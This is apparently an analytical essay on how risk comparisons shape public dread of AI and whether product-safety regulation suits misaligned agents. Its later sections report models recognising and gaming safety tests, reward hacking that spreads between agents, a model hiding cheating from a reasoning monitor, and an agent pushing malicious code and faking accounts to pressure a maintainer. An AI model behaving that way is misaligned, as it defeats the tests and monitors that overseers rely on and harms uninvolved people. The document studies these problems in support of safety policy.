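Roth and colleagues measured whether people found a comparison acceptable, not whether it changed how risky something seemed. In their reply, Slovic and colleagues reported a small experiment on the second question. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors read that attending the school for three years raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million.

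One group judged the case on that figure. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people, including 88,000 deaths from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from drinking a diet drink with saccharin every day and 11 from eating peanut butter every day. This group was also told that an expert for the company would have no concern about his own family attending the school. A third group saw all of this and then read a reply from the school's expert.

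| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Perceived risk (1–7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos figure | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of the above and the school's expert | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons and the company's expert together lowered perceived risk by about one point. The comparisons probably had some effect of their own. The first group saw them after giving its answers, and 21 of the 30 jurors then lowered their ratings while nobody raised them, though some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The effect on verdicts is less certain. Slovic and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but with groups this small, a standard two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

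The school's expert argued that the average reading could hide higher levels during repairs, that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, and that the children had no choice about attending. His arguments cancelled the whole effect, returning the jurors' ratings of risk to exactly where they had been, even though he conceded that the risk might be "very low". The jurors therefore seem to have counted the unfairness of the exposure as part of its risk.

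The researchers describe the study as modest and its setting as artificial. If the result holds more widely, a comparison that works well in a survey could fail in public debate, where opponents can respond to it, as they would to comparisons of AI with aircraft or cars.

### Informing, reassuring and provoking distrust

Few people can picture a risk of 0.23 in a million, so a comparison with a familiar hazard can inform them by giving a sense of scale. Whether it also reassures them depends on whether they accept the comparison as fair. If they suspect that the speaker chose it to get a convenient answer, they may trust the speaker less.

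The 1988 manual therefore told managers to admit their company's stake in the matter. It also told them not to ask for trust, and to point people towards government inspectors, independent experts and even opponents' estimates. A handout from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) also suggests saying how a risk is worse than the familiar one as well as how it is better, and placing it between a larger risk and a smaller one.

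Few people in the Queensland survey trusted technology companies, so an AI company would start at a disadvantage when making such comparisons. If it compared its product with an airliner, critics would ask which of an airliner's safety checks the product had passed. Campaigners for strict rules have an interest too, and may choose a comparison that makes AI look worse.

This advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The asbestos experiment varied whether a critic replied but used the same company expert throughout, so it can't show how much the speaker's identity matters.

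### Fewer deaths may not mean less dread

Most risk comparisons use numbers of deaths, which may be the wrong measure for reducing dread. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed ratings that 175 people gave in the late 1970s. They used the average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities, leaving out items such as warfare that are dangerous by nature. They calculated how well each rated quality predicted dread and perceived risk when the other qualities stayed the same.

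In the table, a weight of +0.50 means a hazard one standard deviation higher on a quality scored half a standard deviation higher on dread or perceived risk. Asterisks mark weights that were clearly not statistically significant.

| Quality | Weight for dread | Weight for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | +0.57 | +0.77 |
| Immediate effects | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| Catastrophic potential | +0.21 | −0.10* |
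| Expected deaths in an average year | +0.05* | +0.37 |
| Personal pleasure | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |

People rated a hazard as riskier if they thought it killed more people, but they didn't dread it more. A message saying that AI kills fewer people than cars might therefore lower AI's perceived risk and leave dread almost unchanged. That is only a guess, since the weights describe differences between hazards and nobody in the study read such a message. Gregory and Mendelsohn dropped newness and voluntariness because they had so little effect once the other qualities were included. The effect of immediacy is also doubtful, because its weights were no longer significant when Gregory and Mendelsohn recoded the scales.

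Benefits lowered both ratings. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people asked about risk had partly judged whether each hazard left them better or worse off. They suggested that supporters of a technology might do better by pointing out its benefits than by insisting that its risks are small.

A recent experiment on AI fits this suggestion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Because the messages were about the environment, the experiment did not test whether talk of benefits would also calm fears about losing control of AI.

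### Judging a new risk by what it calls to mind

People also compare risks without being prompted. Visschers, Meertens and colleagues (2007), in *How does the general public evaluate risk information?*, gave Dutch volunteers newspaper-style articles about obscure hazards and discussed them in 11 interviews and seven focus groups. Participants mentioned other risks spontaneously more than twice as often as when the interviewer asked for them.

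The choice of comparison could change the conclusion. An article about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, reminded one woman of fatty food, so she decided acrylamide was bad for her health. Another participant thought of fruit sprayed with insecticide and concluded that nobody could avoid such things and that she would accept the risk.

Visschers and colleagues then ran a survey in four weekly parts, which 256 people completed. Participants rated three hazards unfamiliar at the time (food irradiation, bird flu and the transport of chlorine by train) and named a risk that each one reminded them of. A week later they rated the risks they had named. The two ratings correlated at 0.48 for food irradiation, 0.47 for bird flu and 0.40 for chlorine transport.

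Some people rate everything as dangerous, which could produce such correlations by itself. To check this, the researchers also had participants rate unrelated risks. For bird flu and chlorine, the correlation with the unrelated risk was significantly lower, so this tendency can't explain the whole result. For food irradiation, the difference was not significant.

People mostly chose risks of the same kind, such as SARS for bird flu, rather than risks that seemed equally dangerous. The researchers concluded that a known risk may affect how people judge a new one, but said this still needed testing. Participants could equally have formed a view of bird flu first and then judged SARS similarly.

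When people look for something similar to AI, aircraft may not be the first thing they think of. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, found that about 10% of the metaphors likened it to a brain, 8% to a robot and 5% to a library. Others compared it to a tool, a computer or a child. Specialists, however, often compare AI with nuclear power, the internet or aviation, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The public may need some persuading that these comparisons are relevant.

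### Does it matter how AI is described?

Calling AI a tool or an agent is also a kind of comparison, because each word suggests something familiar. The closest experiments vary how independent or human-like AI sounds.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total. In the first, 254 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. Half read that it couldn't turn itself on or act independently. The other half read that it acted completely independently, and that it had once turned itself on and decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing its calculations. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI in general may harm people.

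The people who read about the independent assistant scored about half a point higher (0.28 standard deviations). They were not significantly more likely to support bans on advanced AI. Across the four experiments, autonomy raised the perceived threat of AI but had no effect on support for bans.

This experiment is probably the best evidence on whether people find an agent more threatening than a tool. Corion even changed its own goal, though only to something harmless. But no group read a neutral description, so the result could mean that independence alarmed people, that its absence reassured them, or both.

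Describing AI in human terms seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading articles about either chatbot-style language models or systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described how the models "think", while others referred to the "mechanisms" behind them. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence on 12 of the 13 measures, including fears about losing control, favoured the conclusion that the wording made no difference.

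Another 97 people read three articles about the dangers of AI, one of which warned that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the first change, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing the factor was 37. The results on loss of control were inconclusive, which is surprising given that the articles were about catastrophic risk.

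Some of the change in answers about safety testing could come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading, always in the same order. They used the same question both times for AI's effect on society. Neither result isolates the effect of the nuclear comparison, because it was one passage among many warnings.

These experiments suggest that people react more to what a text claims about AI than to the words it uses. Replacing "agent" with "product" would probably change their reactions little if the rest of the message stayed the same, but telling them that a system can't act independently might change their reactions more.

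### Concrete harms or extinction?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people who want stricter rules for AI should warn about harms closer to everyday life rather than extinction. They say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore expect campaigns about jobs and children to mobilise more people, and they say the resulting laws could also reduce catastrophic risks.

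Only one part of this argument rests on a new experiment. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

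The test is good evidence of which of these 18 messages people prefer. It doesn't show that any of them would make people act, because participants only predicted what would motivate them. It also doesn't measure dread or perceived risk. A person might find a message about extinction terrifying and still think one about jobs is a better reason to sign a petition.

Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero, the middle of the scale. Different wording could also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs.

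The psychological explanations have less support. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred them from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. They also say that laws prompted by everyday harms won't automatically reduce catastrophic risks. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading headlines that warned of extinction made participants think AI more capable of causing existential harm, which gives some reason to doubt that people simply shut out such warnings.

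The idea that concreteness helps has some experimental support from outside AI. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI system to write a story about their own lives after a policy change or disaster. Compared with reading a short description, this made cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effects on policy attitudes were uneven, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security.

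A real example can make a catastrophic risk concrete. In focus groups described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants at first dismissed warnings about future AI as conjecture. The research firm then replaced quotations from technology leaders with an account of a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants in the later groups had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer considered the future dangers implausible. The two rounds had different participants, who were not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it suggests that extinction warnings may have done badly in 2025 partly because they lacked a real example.

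### The missing test of a product-safety analogy

No study appears to have measured how a product-safety analogy affects dread of AI. Research on other hazards allows some guesses, given here from most to least confident.

A comparison that makes AI look statistically safe would probably lower its perceived risk for a while, as the table of risks did for asbestos, though a good reply could undo that. The initial effect might well be smaller than it was for asbestos, because the asbestos jurors had a precise figure to compare and no such figure exists for advanced AI.

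Dread would probably change less than perceived risk, because expected deaths hardly predicted dread in Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis. An analogy might reduce dread if it convinced people that AI has no goals of its own and that someone can always switch it off. Pauketat and colleagues' result offers some support for this, but they measured perceived harm rather than dread, and the effect was small.

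The analogy could also make people more worried. Someone who hears that AI is a product like an aircraft may feel calmer, or may wonder why AI doesn't have to pass the same tests. Noetel uses aviation to raise that question. No existing research shows which reaction would be more common.

Researchers could test whether comparisons change how risky AI seems by giving people the same description of an advanced AI system, randomly paired with a comparison to aircraft, a comparison to nuclear reactors or no comparison. Participants would then rate dread, perceived risk and support for regulation separately. Each group would need about 200 people to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Corion's independence had on perceived harm. Researchers could double the number of groups to test the effect of a critic's reply to the comparison, and double it again to test whether people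 react differently when the speaker works for an AI company.

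## Does treating AI as a product hide what is different about misaligned agents?

Whether it is accurate to compare AI with a product such as an aircraft depends on how the two behave, not on how the comparison affects people.

People who favour the *product-safety analogy* think the methods used to make aircraft, medicines and cars safe can also make AI safe. Critics doubt those methods suit misaligned AI agents, which act on their own and pursue goals nobody intended.

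### Most AI harms today are product harms

A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a defect, and a criminal who clones a voice to commit fraud is misusing a product. Product safety already deals with both kinds of problem.

Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Better testing could have caught that mistake.

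Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is harmless or unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

Their best evidence comes from the history of other industries. Steamboat owners, meatpackers, mining companies and early airlines all cut corners on safety because customers couldn't judge it and other people bore much of the harm from accidents. Inspections, standards and liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) ended the race to cut corners by making unsafe practices expensive. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises their argument as saying that an early period of safety chaos is normal for a new technology. If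 so, today's trouble with AI doesn't show that AI is exceptional.

The pattern may already be repeating with self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which had a cautious reputation, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Three companies are too few to prove much, but safety clearly affected what happened to Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Regulators have been slow to act on it, partly because it is much harder to show that a news feed caused a particular harm than to trace a crash to a car.

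Older industries did not become safe entirely without dread. Americans in the 2013 ratings still dreaded flying somewhat, although they considered it safe enough. Public alarm also helped bring about safety rules. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months.

### Who would pay?

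In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) looked for rules in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that could be applied to AI. Aviation software makers must document their work from start to finish so that regulators can audit it. Aviation rules also treat automation as a tool, so some person or company is always answerable for it. A nuclear operator must pay even for harm done by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and Kierans and colleagues would hold AI companies similarly responsible for misuse of their systems.

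Courts could apply some of this without new laws. In a 1932 American case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had not taken the required care because the boat had no working radio, although many tugs didn't carry one. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Voluntary US government guidance suggests that AI developers prepare a plan for halting an unacceptably risky system. Kierans and colleagues argue that a company without such a plan could be liable for the damage that follows, even if its competitors have no plan either.

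Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Since 1957, American law has capped the nuclear industry's liability, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap doesn't limit the danger.

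The cause can also be hard to establish. When a doctor follows an AI system's advice and the patient dies, it may be impossible to tell whether the doctor or the software was at fault. Fault would be even easier to dispute if an agent had worked unsupervised for days.

### What product safety takes for granted

Testing, liability and accident investigation work well for aircraft partly because aircraft have some convenient properties. An aircraft that flies well in tests usually flies well in service. Its parts mostly fail independently, so a backup helps. Inspecting a wing doesn't make its cracks harder to find. A crash leaves wreckage and people to study it. Passengers board the same design that the regulator approved.

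A misaligned agent might have none of these properties. But several familiar hazards lack one or two of them, and people have found ways to cope.

### When a system can recognise a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a new model often suspected during testing that it was being evaluated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported the same tendency in Chinese models, which had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

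A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic had an AI judge examine its models' internal workings during safety audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the judge linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

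A small experiment on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that models can behave better when they recognise a test. The model cheated in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. If the 34% rate reflected real use, a test that the model recognised would understate its cheating almost fivefold. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) calls the work "very tentative". It took a couple of days, and this comparison used a single artificial task.

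OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a false description of that purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from a true one. A model can therefore fail a test because it has misunderstood the test's purpose, and still behave well in ordinary work.

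Both results make test scores hard to interpret, though neither proves that models are hiding bad intentions. Even specialists can disagree about the same models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the UK institute and Anthropic differed over why newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5. The improvement could have come from better training or from the newer models recognising the tests.

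Product testers have been misled before. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while the cars were being driven, and Europe later made road tests compulsory.

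As the Volkswagen case shows, regulators don't have to abandon product safety to cope with a product that behaves differently under test. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model can learn during training to treat tests differently without anyone having decided that it should, and its developers may not know.

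AI companies have their own version of the road test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and in use, as well as running fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. This combination seems necessary. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after its first review, when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring.

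Rare failures would be hard to rule out by testing even if a model behaved the same way in tests as in real use. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 30 million, the figure Noetel gave for the risk of death on a flight, would take about 90 million tests without a failure. Aircraft makers don't need that many test flights, because they can work out the risk of a rare disaster from how often each part fails.

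### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Such calculations depend on which failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one flight in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as dirty fluid, both pumps fail on about one flight in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

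Copies of an AI model have the same weaknesses, so they may all fail in the same situation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and compare it to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. This risk is one of their reasons for opposing policies that would concentrate control of powerful AI.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Honest agents either reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents wrote code to produce the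 wrong answer that the test expected.

The results below come from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model. Some agents worked alone. Others could open a record of their teammates' work, which in most cases was marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the largest experiment, 256 agents formed a network in which each could see the work of six neighbours.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
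|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it (171 of 172 rejected) | 34% |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

A test of single agents would have been very misleading about how a team behaves. If 16 agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, about one would cheat on average, and the chance of at least one cheat would be 69%. But if an automatic check accepted one cheat and the other 15 agents saw it, about 14 of them would probably copy it.

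The agents did not always cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings also reduced cheating when one teammate had cheated and the record carried no "accepted" label. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, while 12 did after one warning from an honest agent and 2 did after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

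Vaid tested only programming problems of this one type and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents may have copied simply because they saw something that worked in a teammate's code. The study is therefore good evidence that rule-breaking can spread among agents, but it doesn't show that they share a hidden goal.

Ordinary machines don't always fail independently either. The sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026), used the term "normal accident" for disasters in which several failures interact in ways nobody understands at the time. But dirty fluid in one aircraft doesn't contaminate the next. The cheating in Vaid's networks did spread, which made it more like an infection than a mechanical fault.

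### Hazards that adapt

A safeguard can change an AI system if developers use it in training, whereas strengthening a bridge doesn't change the wind. Vaid recounts an experiment from 2025 in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected cheating. When the researchers penalised the model for what the monitor detected, it kept cheating under heavy training but wrote reasoning that concealed its intentions.

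This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because the training favours whatever behaviour the monitor misses. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. The drug kills the vulnerable ones, and the survivors multiply.

Terrorists deliberately adapt to safeguards. Airports searched passengers more thoroughly after the attacks of September 2001, but a man carried explosives onto a flight in his shoes that December, and another hid some in his underwear in 2009. A misaligned agent would be like the bacteria if training had merely favoured behaviour that escapes notice, but more like the terrorists if it could recognise a safeguard and plan a way round it.

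Societies defend against epidemics and terrorism continuously. Doctors watch for new strains and update vaccines, and security services look for new plots. This may be a better model for handling a misaligned agent than certifying it as safe before sale. Developers also have advantages that doctors and security services lack, since they can inspect the system's internal workings, retrain it or switch it off, at least while it remains under their control.

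Those advantages are the main reason Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They add that AI can help to detect deception, and that many of the best defences lie outside the model. For example, a company can give an agent access only to what it needs or install a circuit breaker that halts it when something looks wrong, and neither measure requires the agent to have good intentions.

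The argument is convincing for agents that people can still observe well. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. Even if deception is an engineering problem, engineers may not solve it in time.

### Accidents that leave someone to learn from them

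Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed what they did. Something similar is starting to happen with AI. In July 2026, AI agents in the UK institute's cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The incident caused no real-world harm.

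The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of its testing, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Companies have also started to report incidents. In September, Chan's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* covered OpenAI's release of six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour, along with a system for disclosing more.

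This supports the product-safety analogy, because small accidents led to real changes. But the analogy holds only while people can still make changes. After a loss of control, investigators might understand exactly what went wrong and still be unable to fix it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that loss of control would come gradually and then suddenly, which leaves time for warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

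Trying an AI system on minor tasks first should catch one that misunderstands its instructions or lacks common sense. It is less certain to catch one that behaves well while the stakes are low and differently once it has more power. Nobody has shown that a current system has a long-term plan of this kind, but if one did, its good record on minor tasks would be falsely reassuring.

Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem, since they can't wait to learn from a series of meltdowns how to build reactors. Their regulators use safety cases, in which an operator lists the ways a disaster could happen and argues that the plant is protected against them. Kierans and colleagues note that researchers are adapting safety cases to AI. So the product-safety analogy doesn't depend entirely on learning from disasters, though a safety case for an AI agent would still need tests and monitoring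 that people could trust.

### Approving a design that doesn't stay the same

When a manufacturer alters an aircraft, regulators can check the change before passengers board. AI developers may not know everything that has changed in a new model, because it can acquire abilities in training that they didn't expect. Kierans and colleagues cite this as one limit of the comparison with aviation. They also argue that a company would have to fully retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability, whereas it might fix a software bug with a small repair.

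AI can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. An unfinished airliner threatens few people outside the factory, but a company may use its most advanced model internally for a long time, with broad permissions and no outside inspection. A regulator who checked only finished products would miss that period.

Regulators could address much of this by inspecting development as well as the finished model, and by treating every major version as a new product. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends staged release and repeated authorisation, so that approval would not last indefinitely.

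Behaviour that changes while the model stays the same is harder to deal with. The agents in Vaid's experiments had the same underlying model and the same rule against cheating whether they worked alone or in teams. Medicines are a partial precedent, because a drug can be safe by itself and dangerous in combination with another, and regulators ask manufacturers to study such interactions. But an agent may encounter far more combinations of tasks, tools and other agents than anyone could test.

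Narayanan and Kapoor have helped develop better tests themselves. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a proposal they co-wrote to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. For instance, if two agents both succeed in 90% of tasks, but one fails on the same few tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably, the first would be much easier to use safely.

Each way in which agents differ from ordinary products has some precedent. Volkswagen's cars recognised tests, worms spread between computers and bacteria adapt to drugs. A misaligned agent could do all three, and that combination is the best reason to doubt that rules written for aircraft are enough. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, AI isn't necessarily continuous with earlier technologies.

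### What the nine scales would miss

The scales that psychologists have used since 1978 would pick up some of these differences.

| How a misaligned agent might differ from an ordinary product | What the nine scales record |
|---|---|
| A single failure could kill a great many people | Covered by the chronic–catastrophic scale |
| It is new, and scientists don't fully understand it | Covered by newness and known to science |
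| Nobody can correct it or switch it off | Partly covered by control, which asks only whether those exposed can protect themselves |
| It behaves differently in tests | Nothing |
| Its failures spread to other systems | Only the possible death toll |
| It changes in response to safeguards | Nothing |
| It pursues a goal | Nothing |

Suppose people rated two threats to a city: a badly maintained chemical plant, and a misaligned agent that has taken over the controls of a similar plant. They might give both much the same ratings for dread, control, severity and catastrophic potential. If the other ratings matched too, the hazards would occupy the same point on the map, and the map would correctly predict that the public wanted strict regulation of both. But it wouldn't show that a better valve could solve the first problem, while the agent might find a way to get around one.

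This gap did not matter much for most of the hazards on the 1978 list. Even handguns, which people use to kill, have no goals of their own. But goals may affect how people think about hazards in general. People group homicide with war and terrorism even though its ratings differ from theirs, possibly because somebody intends the harm in all three.

Researchers could add two questions, one about whether a hazard changes in ways that get round people's precautions and one about whether the harm comes from something trying to achieve a goal. Epidemics should score high on the first and low on the second, terrorism high on both, and aircraft low on both. If people rated misaligned AI similarly to terrorism, and the new ratings helped to predict perceived risk after accounting for dread, the map would need another dimension.

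The experiment with the imaginary assistant Corion hints that people notice something of this kind. But Corion was described as having both independence and a changed goal, so the result can't show which of them worried readers.

### Does the analogy calm people, mislead them or raise their standards?

People make three different claims about the product-safety analogy, and the evidence for each is different.

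Comparing AI with familiar products may lower dread to an appropriate level. This is reasonable for self-driving cars and medical software, where the comparison could correct fears that the safety records don't justify. The comparison is much less useful for misaligned agents, because advanced AI has no safety record equivalent to aviation's. Someone who dreaded losing control of AI and felt calmer after hearing about airliners would have learned nothing about how likely that loss of control was.

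The more careful supporters of the product analogy acknowledge what is different about misaligned agents. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss deception and agents that escape and copy themselves, even though they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks. Kierans and colleagues state where the comparison with aviation fails. It is therefore unfair to these supporters to claim that the analogy hides the differences. The claim is more plausible for a short message such as "AI is just another product", because few listeners would know which properties of aircraft to leave out. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, admires the phrase "AI as Normal Technology" but predicts that people will misinterpret it, though constructively.

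Nobody has tested what people infer from such a message. Researchers could show it to half of a sample and then ask everyone whether an AI system that had passed its safety tests might behave differently afterwards. If those who read the message were less likely to say yes than those who didn't, the message would have hidden a real difference.

The last claim is that the analogy makes people demand more safety. The Queensland survey's result on aviation shows that people can use the comparison to express a demand for safety. It does not show whether the comparison creates that demand, because the survey had no group that answered without hearing about aviation.

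Which product AI is compared to probably matters a great deal. The Americans surveyed in 2013 wanted cars to be much safer, so a promise to make AI "as safe as a car" would set a standard they already considered too low. Even aviation's standard might do little about misaligned agents if companies met it only by running more tests that their models could recognise as tests.
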